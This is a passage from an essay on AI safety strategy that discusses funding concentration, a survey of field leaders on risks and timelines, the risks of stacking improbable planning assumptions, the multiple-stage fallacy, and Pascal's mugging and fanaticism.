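Concentration is much easier to see in funding. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the two account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and that other donors could correct their blind spots.

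*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main donors, lists roughly $550 million in funding for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million, or nearly three-quarters. It projects that Coefficient Giving will give $1 billion of about $1.8 billion in 2026, or 56%. The share would fall mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out governments and AI companies.

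Governments are an important source of AI safety funding, though probably less important than one dataset suggests. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its itemized grants from all sources total about $335 million for 2024 through mid-2026. But Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), so the dataset must be missing a good deal of philanthropy.

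A dominant funder could still spread its money well across scenarios. In 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams specialize by theme and hedge across timelines, and the head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of their work is worth doing even if timelines are long. The organization hasn't published how much money each team gets.

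Coefficient Giving says it can usually point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. A difference that large suggests that some areas get too little funding, but the gaps it describes have more to do with politics than with AI scenarios. For example, Good Ventures may not suit some conservative policy groups, and many grantees don't want to depend on one donor. Coefficient Giving also has a reason to quote a high figure, because it is appealing for more donors.

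One example of a blind spot comes from Coefficient Giving, which was slow to act on its own view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and was still catching up in 2025.

Critics worry about funders' influence on the field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, argues that close ties between funders and researchers lead the field to gather in a few small clusters. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the surge of interest on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave several reasons why colleagues had joined in, including "Students need advisors" and "Funders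 need grant recipients."

The grant data in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* seem to contradict Hendrycks's explanation, but they can't rule it out because they omit much philanthropic funding and everything Anthropic spends on its own researchers. The data show only about $1 million going to interpretability, while the number of papers rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

### A second large funder

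Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argues in Funding Anthropalypse (2026) that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice the size. He expects employees and founders of AI companies to give away tens of billions of dollars, and he wants them to use the money to build up other grantmakers. One program officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He also thinks people hedge against each other's mistakes better in separate organizations than in one office.

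The objections he takes most seriously are that new funders would make worse grants at first, might poach or copy the staff of existing ones, and could back harmful projects that a single careful funder would have refused. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project 40% of the time and wrongly backs a harmful one 10% of the time, two independent funders would leave good projects unfunded 16% of the time but fund harmful ones 19% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common and how damaging the harmful projects are. If the second funder hires from the same circle and reaches the same verdicts, the rates stay close to 40% and 10%.

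Lewars replies that a handful of professional funders who share information would avoid most of the danger. He runs a donor advisory business and a small fund, and tells readers to discount his advice accordingly. The case for funder diversity is strong, but in AI safety the expected growth of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation may already be providing some of that diversity.

### What the field's leaders would change

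In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders who work on threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Their median year for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

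The survey's respondents then rated whether people working on these threats should put more or less effort into various risks, from −2 to +2. AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 (73%) wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward less, as leverage arguments about timelines would predict.

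Respondents could also choose, from a list of 14 areas, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy came first, followed by policy and governance, corporate advocacy and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15%. The question was about extra resources, so the low rank doesn't mean respondents consider technical research unimportant.

The question about risks was also ambiguous. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others may have assumed that support for every risk could grow. One respondent said that all the risks deserved much more support, and that their answers mostly reflected which were most neglected. A mean of −0.14 could come from a real wish to shift resources or from a mixture of the two readings.

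One critic thought the result was partly due to how the organizers ran the event. They had invited people who largely shared the outlook of one cluster of effective altruist organizations, and the reading list included memos by prominent members of that cluster who argued for more work on the risk of human takeover. The critic guessed that this cluster does perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

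An organizer agreed that the guest list leaned that way and that some people had answered after seeing the memos and the agenda. But the organizers had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and those about risks from AI that obeys its users did well. The organizer also thought many people had probably answered before reading any of this, but didn't have full data. Another commenter had listed five other schools of thought, including MIRI and academic machine learning, and an attendee thought the event represented two or three of them decently.

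Selection matters at least as much for the timelines. The middle half of the summit's answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the dates given for full automation of jobs ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The surveys used different definitions, and AI progressed quickly between them, but people who expect advanced AI to arrive late are also less likely to become leaders in AI safety.

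Experts outside that circle disagree more about which threats matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts) and power centralization (23.5%). Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

Safety researchers disagreed in much the same way before the current boom. In 2021, 75 of them estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause if AI led to an existential catastrophe. The median estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, but at least one person gave each scenario 70% or more. The survey is too old to describe the field now, and it asked about people's opinions rather than what they worked on.

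### Is the field betting on early AI?

Two people have judged how the field as a whole divides its effort between early and late scenarios. In his Forethought essay, Ord writes that people who work on making AI go well already hedge strongly against an early arrival, and may even have started betting on it. He sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and suspects that people undervalue projects that need five years or more to produce results. He isn't sure, because it is "hard to know the full portfolio".

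Levin guesses in his Multiplier post that the field's allocation may not be far from his leverage-adjusted weights, which put 44% before 2029 and 13% after 2036. He works for the largest funder, so he probably sees more of the portfolio than most people do, but he is also judging his own organization's choices.

These judgments are compatible. Levin puts 68% of the weight before 2033, while Ord gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. If the field matched Levin's weights exactly, Ord could still think it was betting on early AI. They may actually disagree about how much extra leverage short timelines bring.

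*AI safety landscape and strategic gap* takes the opposite view to Ord's. It argues that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and that non-technical work for short timelines, such as demonstrations for decision-makers, gets too little money. One reason they disagree may be that Ord is judging partly by what people call for, while the paper's argument is about what their projects would achieve. For example, a researcher who is convinced that transformative AI will arrive by 2029 may still be working on something that won't be useful until 2040.

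Levin's weights could at least be checked against how people divide their work. If the 1,100 people in the 2025 count followed them, about 480 would be working mainly on scenarios before 2029 and about 140 on scenarios after 2036. Checking this would require asking people which dates their work is for and how much of its value would remain if those dates were wrong, which no existing survey has done.

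## Stacking several act-as-if assumptions

A project usually depends on more than when transformative AI arrives. A researcher preparing for it to arrive in 2029 may also be counting on a particular kind of AI, a company willing to adopt the results, and rivals who do nothing reckless first. Each of these may be another act-as-if assumption. Stacking means adding such assumptions until the scenario the researcher is planning for is very improbable.

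### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the best-known case against stacking in April 2022, when he proposed "death with dignity". He imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving humanity who has heard strong arguments that it won't work. The person decides to act as if it will, reasoning that if the arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway, so all the expected value lies in scenarios where the scheme works.

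Yudkowsky objects that people who make one act-as-if assumption go on to make more. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that if it is true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it is false. They seldom notice that they have done it again, and they don't keep count. Each assumption makes the scenario they are planning for less probable, and soon it has little to do with the future they would actually predict. He wrote that if an expected-value argument could ever justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them ..."

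The weak point in the schemer's reasoning is the word "doomed", which sets the leverage of all other work at exactly zero. As with the card player's two outs, the favored scenario then gets all the decision weight, whether its credence is 50%, 6% or one in a million, and keeps it however many unlikely assumptions are added. Replacing the zero with a small number changes this. Suppose the scheme would cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point in a scenario with 6% credence, for an expected reduction of 0.06 points. An ordinary plan that cuts the probability by 0.1 points in every scenario is worth more.

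Yudkowsky offered no data for the claim that people don't count their assumptions, but it is plausible because people can make an assumption without putting it into words. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gave the example of someone who adopts a dangerous plan for delaying AI because there seems to be no other way out. This person assumes that nobody on Earth has found, or will find, an approach they missed, and can do so without ever considering the question.

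The limit of one assumption is a rule of thumb. Two assumptions at 90% each have an 81% chance of both holding, which is far better than one assumption at 10%. Yudkowsky meant the limit for people who don't multiply the probabilities, and those who do don't need it.

He also argued that a plan in an untested field usually fails even when it looks promising, so a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has zero. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly everything anyone could try, but the optimizer's curse is a good reason to lower such estimates. Finally, he argued that desperate schemes tend to do harm, since their inventors dismiss objections by saying "we're doomed otherwise" and the schemes take resources from more realistic work.

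### The price of four assumptions

Suppose a team is developing a way for today's AI models to supervise their successors. The project will help only if four things hold. The table gives each an invented probability, conditional on the ones above it.

| Assumption | Probability, given those above | Probability that all so far hold | Good the project must do to match a plan that helps everywhere |
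|---|---|---|---|
| The next systems resemble today's language models | 60% | 60% | 1.7 times as much |
| The leading company adopts the method | 50% | 30% | 3.3 times |
| Models that behave well in tests also do so in use | 50% | 15% | 6.7 times |
| No rival releases a dangerous system first | 40% | 6% | 17 times |

None of the four assumptions is far-fetched. Together they describe a scenario with a credence of 6%, so to match a plan that helps equally in every scenario, the project has to do about 17 times as much good in this one. Levin's multiplier of 3 for short timelines, if it applied here, would make up for the uncertainty of the first assumption but not of the first two combined. A team member who remembers only the first assumption would value the project at ten times what it is worth.

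The requirement is lower if the project still does some good when an assumption fails. If it keeps a tenth of its value in the other 94% of cases, it needs to do only about 6.5 times as much good as the general plan.

Suppose the team could redesign the project to still work after a rival releases a dangerous system. The new version would need only the first three assumptions, which have a 15% chance of all holding, so it is better if it does more than 40% as much good as the original. Removing an assumption is worthwhile whenever the share of the value that the new version keeps is larger than the assumption's probability, provided the other probabilities stay the same. The least likely assumption is therefore usually the first one to try to remove.

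### When stacking does little harm

Some assumptions can be dropped with little effect on the case they support. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* defends MIRI's great confidence that alignment is very difficult, but doesn't treat that much confidence as necessary to conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is that difficult could reach the same conclusion. Someone campaigning for a halt therefore has little need to assume that alignment is very difficult.

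Stacking also does little harm when the assumptions tend to hold or fail together. Suppose AI development is equally likely to be forgiving or unforgiving, and each of four assumptions has a 90% chance of holding in the forgiving case and a 10% chance in the unforgiving one. Each assumption then has a 50% chance overall. If they were independent, all four would hold about 6% of the time. Instead, they all hold about 33% of the time, because once the first assumption holds, development is probably forgiving, which makes the others likely too. The first has a 50% chance of holding, and the next three have chances of 82%, 89% and 90%, each given that the earlier ones hold.

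This doesn't strengthen the case for the supervision project. Its probabilities are conditional, so the 6% already accounts for any tendency of the assumptions to be true together. A team that thinks it has left out a correlation needs to explain which figure should be higher, and why.

### Two kinds of long shot

A project can have a 5% chance of mattering because it is difficult, or because it helps only if the researcher is wrong about the future. Staff at MIRI have asked for more of the difficult projects, which would help a great deal in the scenario they expect. They complain that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relies on optimistic assumptions that would make the research useless if MIRI is right.

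Suppose a theory project has a 5% chance of finding a way to read an AI system's goals, and success would help in the scenario the researcher expects. A training project has a 50% chance of producing a working method, but it would help only if alignment is much easier than the researcher believes, which they think is 10% likely. If success would do the same amount of good in both cases, the two projects are worth about the same.

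The difference shows when a field runs many projects of one kind. Twenty independent theory projects have a 64% chance of at least one success. Twenty training projects have at most a 10% chance of producing anything useful, because they all rely on the same assumption. The training projects will also look better while they are under way, because about half of them will produce working methods, papers and grounds for further funding, even in the 90% of cases where none of this work helps.

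One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal compared such work to spending a lifetime trying to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As the evidence comes in, the inventor has to assume more and more, while someone willing to aim lower might have invented a flying car.

Yudkowsky also expected that if humanity survives, it will be because his understanding of AI turns out to be wrong in some helpful, unpredicted way, and because people who had stayed realistic were ready to take advantage of it. He had been saying this since at least 2021. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects the remarks, including one that preparing for an "unknown miracle" probably means doing as well as possible in the scenario one expects.

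Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose there are 50 possible helpful surprises, each with a 0.2% chance, and at most one will happen. A plan built around one of them has a 0.2% chance of being useful. Skilled people, money and a reputation for honesty would help with any of the 50, so even if they were only a tenth as useful as the right plan, their expected value would be five times that of a plan for one surprise. The advantage disappears if they are no more than a fiftieth as useful as the right plan.

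Nobody can observe which habits the survivors of an AI transition would have, though, so Yudkowsky's picture of them is a conjecture. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) offers a different one, in which humanity avoids catastrophe largely by luck. Yudkowsky thought surprises would more often make the problem harder than easier.

### When people really are doomed otherwise

Ladish accepted most of Yudkowsky's argument and considered his own strategy identical, but objected mainly to the slogan. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that they had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying every plan would fail. Ladish conceded that "playing to your outs" might encourage people to base plans on comforting but unlikely assumptions, but he thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

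A commenter answered that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. A slogan that inspires most readers could still do harm overall if it drives a few of them to desperate measures. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but took some comfort that people drawn to rash plans tend to execute them badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example is not very reassuring, since the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

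Yudkowsky's own answer to the problem of motivation was to measure progress by how much it multiplies humanity's odds, as in his 2017 dialogue. Doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 ten times would make them about even, although he warned readers not to expect that. Measuring progress this way lets people see that their work counts without imagining a better scenario than the one they believe in.

The better defense of playing to outs is that "we're doomed otherwise" is sometimes true. An assumption that every available plan needs doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose no safety work will matter if a rival releases a dangerous system first. Then even the plan that supposedly helps in every scenario needs the assumption that no rival does so, and the supervision project has to do only 6.7 times as much good as that plan, instead of 17 times, to be the better choice. If every plan needed all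 four assumptions, the project would have to do only slightly more good than the alternative.

This is why Ladish's distinction between comfortable improbabilities and things that have to go right for anyone to survive makes sense. He didn't know of any outs, and was working on things he thought an out might require. If survival does require several things, the best one to work on is the one whose probability a person can raise by the largest factor. Raising one requirement from 10% to 20% doubles the chance of getting them all, while raising another from 60% to 70% increases it by only a sixth.

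It is hard to know whether every plan needs the same assumption, because that is a claim about all possible plans, including ones nobody has thought of. People are most tempted to make this claim about the assumption their own work depends on.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make a scenario look much less likely than it is. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticizes an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

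Yudkowsky blamed several habits for errors like this. Forecasters judge the later stages by what they know today, instead of imagining that they have already seen the earlier stages succeed. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

Nate Soares of MIRI made the same complaint about an estimate of AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had split the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares observes that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject.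 He adds that survival can also be split into steps. If it requires twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, then hedged probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give humanity only a 22.5% chance.

Carlsmith replied that some claims have many parts. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability, and splitting it up is the right way to see that. He raised his estimate to more than 10% a year after his report, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

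*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most extreme case. It multiplies ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% for getting AI's running costs below $25 an hour to 95% for avoiding a severe depression, and gets 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer, but argued that their method was still fair because every step was necessary and every probability was conditional. Even ten steps at 80% each would give only 11%.

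Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure looks far too low now. They gave a 24% chance that, by 2043, people would invent the necessary algorithms and find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do. Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35–65% chance of AI that outdoes top experts before 2028. The milestones differ, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also required cheap robots and a huge expansion of chip production. But the gap on the software steps alone suggests that careful conditioning didn't keep their estimate from being too low.

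Yudkowsky's worst example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine properly that several surprising things have already happened. But he thought that going through the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses routinely estimate sales this way, from the share of customers who get through each step, and do much better than by guessing the total.

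Both sides can be right, because they are warning about different people. People listing obstacles to an event they doubt tend to add steps and underestimate the probability of each, while people with a project they like tend to leave steps out, a habit Yudkowsky described in 2022. If the supervision team assigned its four probabilities just to sound modest, and each should be 80%, the scenario has a 41% chance and the project needs to do only about 2.4 times as much good as the general plan.

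Soares's remedy is to break down the opposing case as well, and this works for projects too, because few plans help in every scenario. If the team's alternative is a policy campaign that needs both a sympathetic government and a working enforcement scheme, each with a 50% chance, its scenario has a credence of 25%. The supervision project then has to do about four times as much good as the campaign, rather than 17 times as much.

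*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which supporters of an agenda can also make. They list many separate ways the agenda might help and give each a modest probability. If ten routes each have a 10% chance of working and are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. That chance is much lower if most of the routes depend on the same assumption.

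### Assuming that alignment is easy

The hardest case is the assumption that alignment will turn out to be easy. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* treats the choice of whether to act on this assumption as a comparison of decision weights. Hard alignment means that powerful AI systems will by default pursue things people don't care about and destroy everything of value along the way. Easy alignment means that some part of that picture is wrong. The paper presents acting as if alignment were easy as an understandable but mistaken response to thinking the hard problem is hopeless. It argues that the hard scenario is likely enough, and the author's plan for it promising enough, to keep working on.

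The choice between the easy and hard scenarios depends mainly on how promising each one is. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* estimates a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is easy. At that risk, the success curve has a slope of 0.09. If humanity has a 1% chance in the hard scenario, the slope there is about 0.01, so someone who gives the easy scenario more than about 10% credence should work on it. If humanity's chance in the hard scenario is 10%, the slopes are equal, and the easy scenario is the better choice only above 50% credence.

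People can therefore agree on how likely easy alignment is and still choose different work. The calculation also treats "easy" as a single assumption, but a plan that relies on it often needs other things too, such as companies that use the easy methods and have time to apply them. The probability of each has to be multiplied in.

Many people who work as if alignment were easy aren't making an act-as-if assumption, because they think it probably is easy. One commenter on the post about hard alignment wrote that such work had nothing to do with playing to outs, since the hard version of the problem rested on mistaken models of reality. The commenter's evidence was pretraining from human feedback, which builds human preferences into a language model from the start of its training. Another commenter replied that nobody had direct evidence of what happens when developers then train such a model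 to act as an agent.

Leverage has no bearing on that kind of disagreement, which is about evidence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have so far met only the easy version of one central problem, models taking on a misaligned character. It is easy, he argued, because people can readily check that those characters are misaligned. A commenter on the post didn't expect the problem to get much harder, since the characters come from human text and have roughly human abilities. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the case for optimism as a forecast, with specific stories. In one, developers create a trustworthy AI replacement for human researchers, which solves the remaining problems.

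Someone who believes such a forecast should say so, and change their mind if the evidence goes against it. Someone who finds it unlikely but plans on it anyway should provide the calculation above. Both may be doing the same research, so a colleague can't tell them apart without asking how likely each thinks the forecast is.

Pessimists stack assumptions too. In a discussion on the page *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, one participant describes how easy it is to concentrate on scenarios with short timelines, a sudden jump in capabilities and no alignment by default. Those scenarios are close to hopeless, and planning for them draws people toward ideas with serious downsides, such as a single AI project that nobody else can challenge. If the conditional probabilities of the three assumptions are 50%, 40% and 60%, the credence in all three together is 12%. A project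 powerful enough to help in those scenarios could do a great deal of damage in the other 88%.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* replaces the choice between easy and hard with a scale from very easy to impossible, and treats research as a way of dealing with more and more of that scale. The scale makes it easier to see how much an assumption limits the chance that research will help. If a researcher gives each of ten levels a 10% chance, a method that works at only one level has a 10% chance of helping. Extending it to three neighboring levels raises that chance to 40%, which is worth doing even if the extended version is only a third as effective at each level.

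## Very improbable scenarios with very large stakes

People who stack assumptions often don't notice how improbable their scenario has become. Others know their scenario is very improbable but choose it anyway because the stakes would be very large if it were real. They are applying the decision-weight rule in a way that can let one scenario determine a whole plan.

This happens when the claimed stakes grow faster than the credence shrinks. Suppose a person considers four scenarios, and in each one their work would save a thousand times as many lives as in the one before. The table compares two ways their credence might fall.

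| Lives saved | Credence, if it falls tenfold each time | Expected lives | Credence, if it falls a thousandfold each time | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 100 |

Suppose a plan weights four scenarios, with a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion lives at stake, by multiplying credence by stakes. If credence falls tenfold at each step, the trillion-life scenario gets 99% of the weight. If someone added a quadrillion-life scenario on the same pattern, that one would get 99%, so the plan would always follow the most extreme scenario anyone had described. If credence falls a thousandfold at each step, the four scenarios count equally. If it falls much faster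 than that, the extreme ones hardly matter.

A plan can reduce the probability of catastrophe by at most 100 percentage points, so its estimated benefit is limited if measured only by that reduction. The estimate can grow without any obvious limit once it also includes the value of the future that would be saved.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in 2007 after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

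A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return many times that amount the next day. Pascal thinks he has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back. The mugger offers 20,000 livres instead, which would be a bargain at those odds. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

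The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any amount of happiness. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, thinks two happy days are exactly twice as good as one, and doesn't mind risk. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected return is 100 happy days for a wallet worth one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

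Pascal had no reason to hand over his wallet as long as his credence that the mugger would deliver fell faster than the promised rewards grew. He lost the wallet because he agreed to a single credence for promises of every size before he heard the offer.

Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause real difficulty, since he would happily give a stranger's claim to such powers less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) he describes a harder version. A common way to set the prior for a hypothesis is to halve it for every extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. A scenario that takes 332 bits to describe then has a prior of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is low enough to dismiss a mugger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But the mugger can offer to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, which takes only a few more words to describe. The stakes can therefore grow far faster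 than this kind of prior shrinks, and the expected value of even a trivial act does not converge to a finite value.

### The case for taking the gamble

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that for any modest good and any probability, however tiny, there is some good so large that having that chance of it is better than having the modest good for certain. Suppose a donor has $2,000. Giving it to one charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria. Another charity studies how to build computers from positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. The donation has a tiny chance of making this work, which would allow infinitely many happy lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value.

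Most people who accept this conclusion do so because it follows from maximizing expected value. Wilkinson argues that people should accept it even if they reject expected value as a general rule. One of his arguments comes from Nick Beckstead, and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents it as a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

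Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has to accept one of three awkward results:

- A reckless theory, which is nearly the same thing as a fanatical one, approves the whole series of trades.
- A timid theory rejects at least one trade, even though the reward would be enormously larger and the probability only slightly lower.
- A non-transitive theory approves each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

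Timidity has strange consequences, even though it sounds sensible. The most natural way to justify it is to say that value has an upper limit. If so, how much good an action does depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might be almost worthless because many good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Wilkinson similarly argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

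The obvious objection to fanaticism is that it is absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are bad. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This shows that people treat very different probabilities alike, but not that they would accept fanaticism if they could tell those probabilities apart.

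Fanaticism is also a poor defense of any particular long shot. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories are "infinity-obsessed", because they rank any chance of an infinite good above any guaranteed finite one. A person who relies on fanaticism to justify planning for an unlikely AI scenario should therefore switch to any scenario with larger stakes, such as the positronium one.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

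Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defended this approach in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. People often justify maximizing expected value by saying that it gives the best results in the long run. Monton replies that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions to expect to win a one-in-a-billion gamble.

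Wilkinson accepts that this makes sense for choices about one's own life, but argues that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, and that if enough of them take good long shots, some will succeed. This reply works only if the long shots are fairly independent, which they aren't when everyone plans for the same improbable scenario.

The main difficulty with discounting small probabilities is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely a person describes it. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe in the next 33 years, equally likely on any day. The chance on any particular day is about 1 in 48,000. A person who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would ignore the catastrophe on every day, and so would ignore it altogether.

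Beckstead and Thomas propose a repair they call tail discounting. It gives an outcome almost no weight only if the chance of getting something at least that good, or at least that bad, is below the threshold. Under this rule the 25% catastrophe counts, whatever its date, and the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days don't. But tail discounting is still a timid theory, so it leads to the same kind of dependence on distant galaxies.

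### The leverage penalty

Pascal's first instinct was to believe large promises less. Yudkowsky credits the economist Robin Hanson with a reason for doing so. If one person's decision settles the fate of N people, only a few in every N people can be in that position. Someone who knows nothing else about their situation should therefore put their chance of being one of them at roughly 1 in N. Yudkowsky calls this reduction a leverage penalty, although it lowers a person's credence in the scenario, not the leverage within it.

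The leverage penalty makes an unsupported promise worth about the same whatever its size, because a 1 in N chance of saving N lives saves one life in expectation. Saving one expected life for the five dollars that Yudkowsky's mugger asks for would still be a bargain, so Yudkowsky also applies the earlier complexity penalty.

The value of the offer then rises in proportion to the strength of the evidence. If the mugger tears open the sky, and the person had thought this a billion times more likely if he was telling the truth than if he was lying, the offer is now worth about a billion lives before the complexity penalty. It would be worth the same if he had promised a thousand times as many lives.

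The title of Yudkowsky's essay refers to the main objection. Pascal's Muggle is someone who can never believe they are in a position to do enormous good (a Muggle, in the Harry Potter books, is a person without magic). Even if the sky opened and the mugger offered to rearrange the planets, the Muggle would still refuse, because nobody can take in enough evidence in a lifetime to overcome odds of one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. The Muggle would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fit every observation if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants.

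Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't update mechanically in such cases. In his view, strong evidence for something they had thought almost impossible suggests that their prior was wrong, and they should reconsider it. He admits that this is not fully coherent and regards the problem as open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?*, an essay sympathetic to lowering credence in large claims, concedes that the penalty doesn't rule out every long-shot gamble.

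It is also fair to suspect a prior that someone adopted because it avoids awkward results in expected value calculations. Credences should reflect how things are, and an awkward result is not evidence about that. Hanson's counting argument helps because it would be a reason to doubt the mugger even if the calculations had no such problem.

The penalty is harmless at any scale that fits inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being in that group is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. But someone who tosses a coin 226 times and writes down the results has no trouble believing the sequence, which was about as improbable. Looking around a room on Earth gives a person far more than 226 bits of evidence about where they are. He adds that large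 stakes don't by themselves make a probability small.

### Is this the most influential time?

MacAskill uses a similar prior to reach a more skeptical conclusion. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he defines a time's influence as the expected good that a unit of resources could do if spent directly at that time instead of invested, which is close to leverage averaged over scenarios. He then considers the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live.

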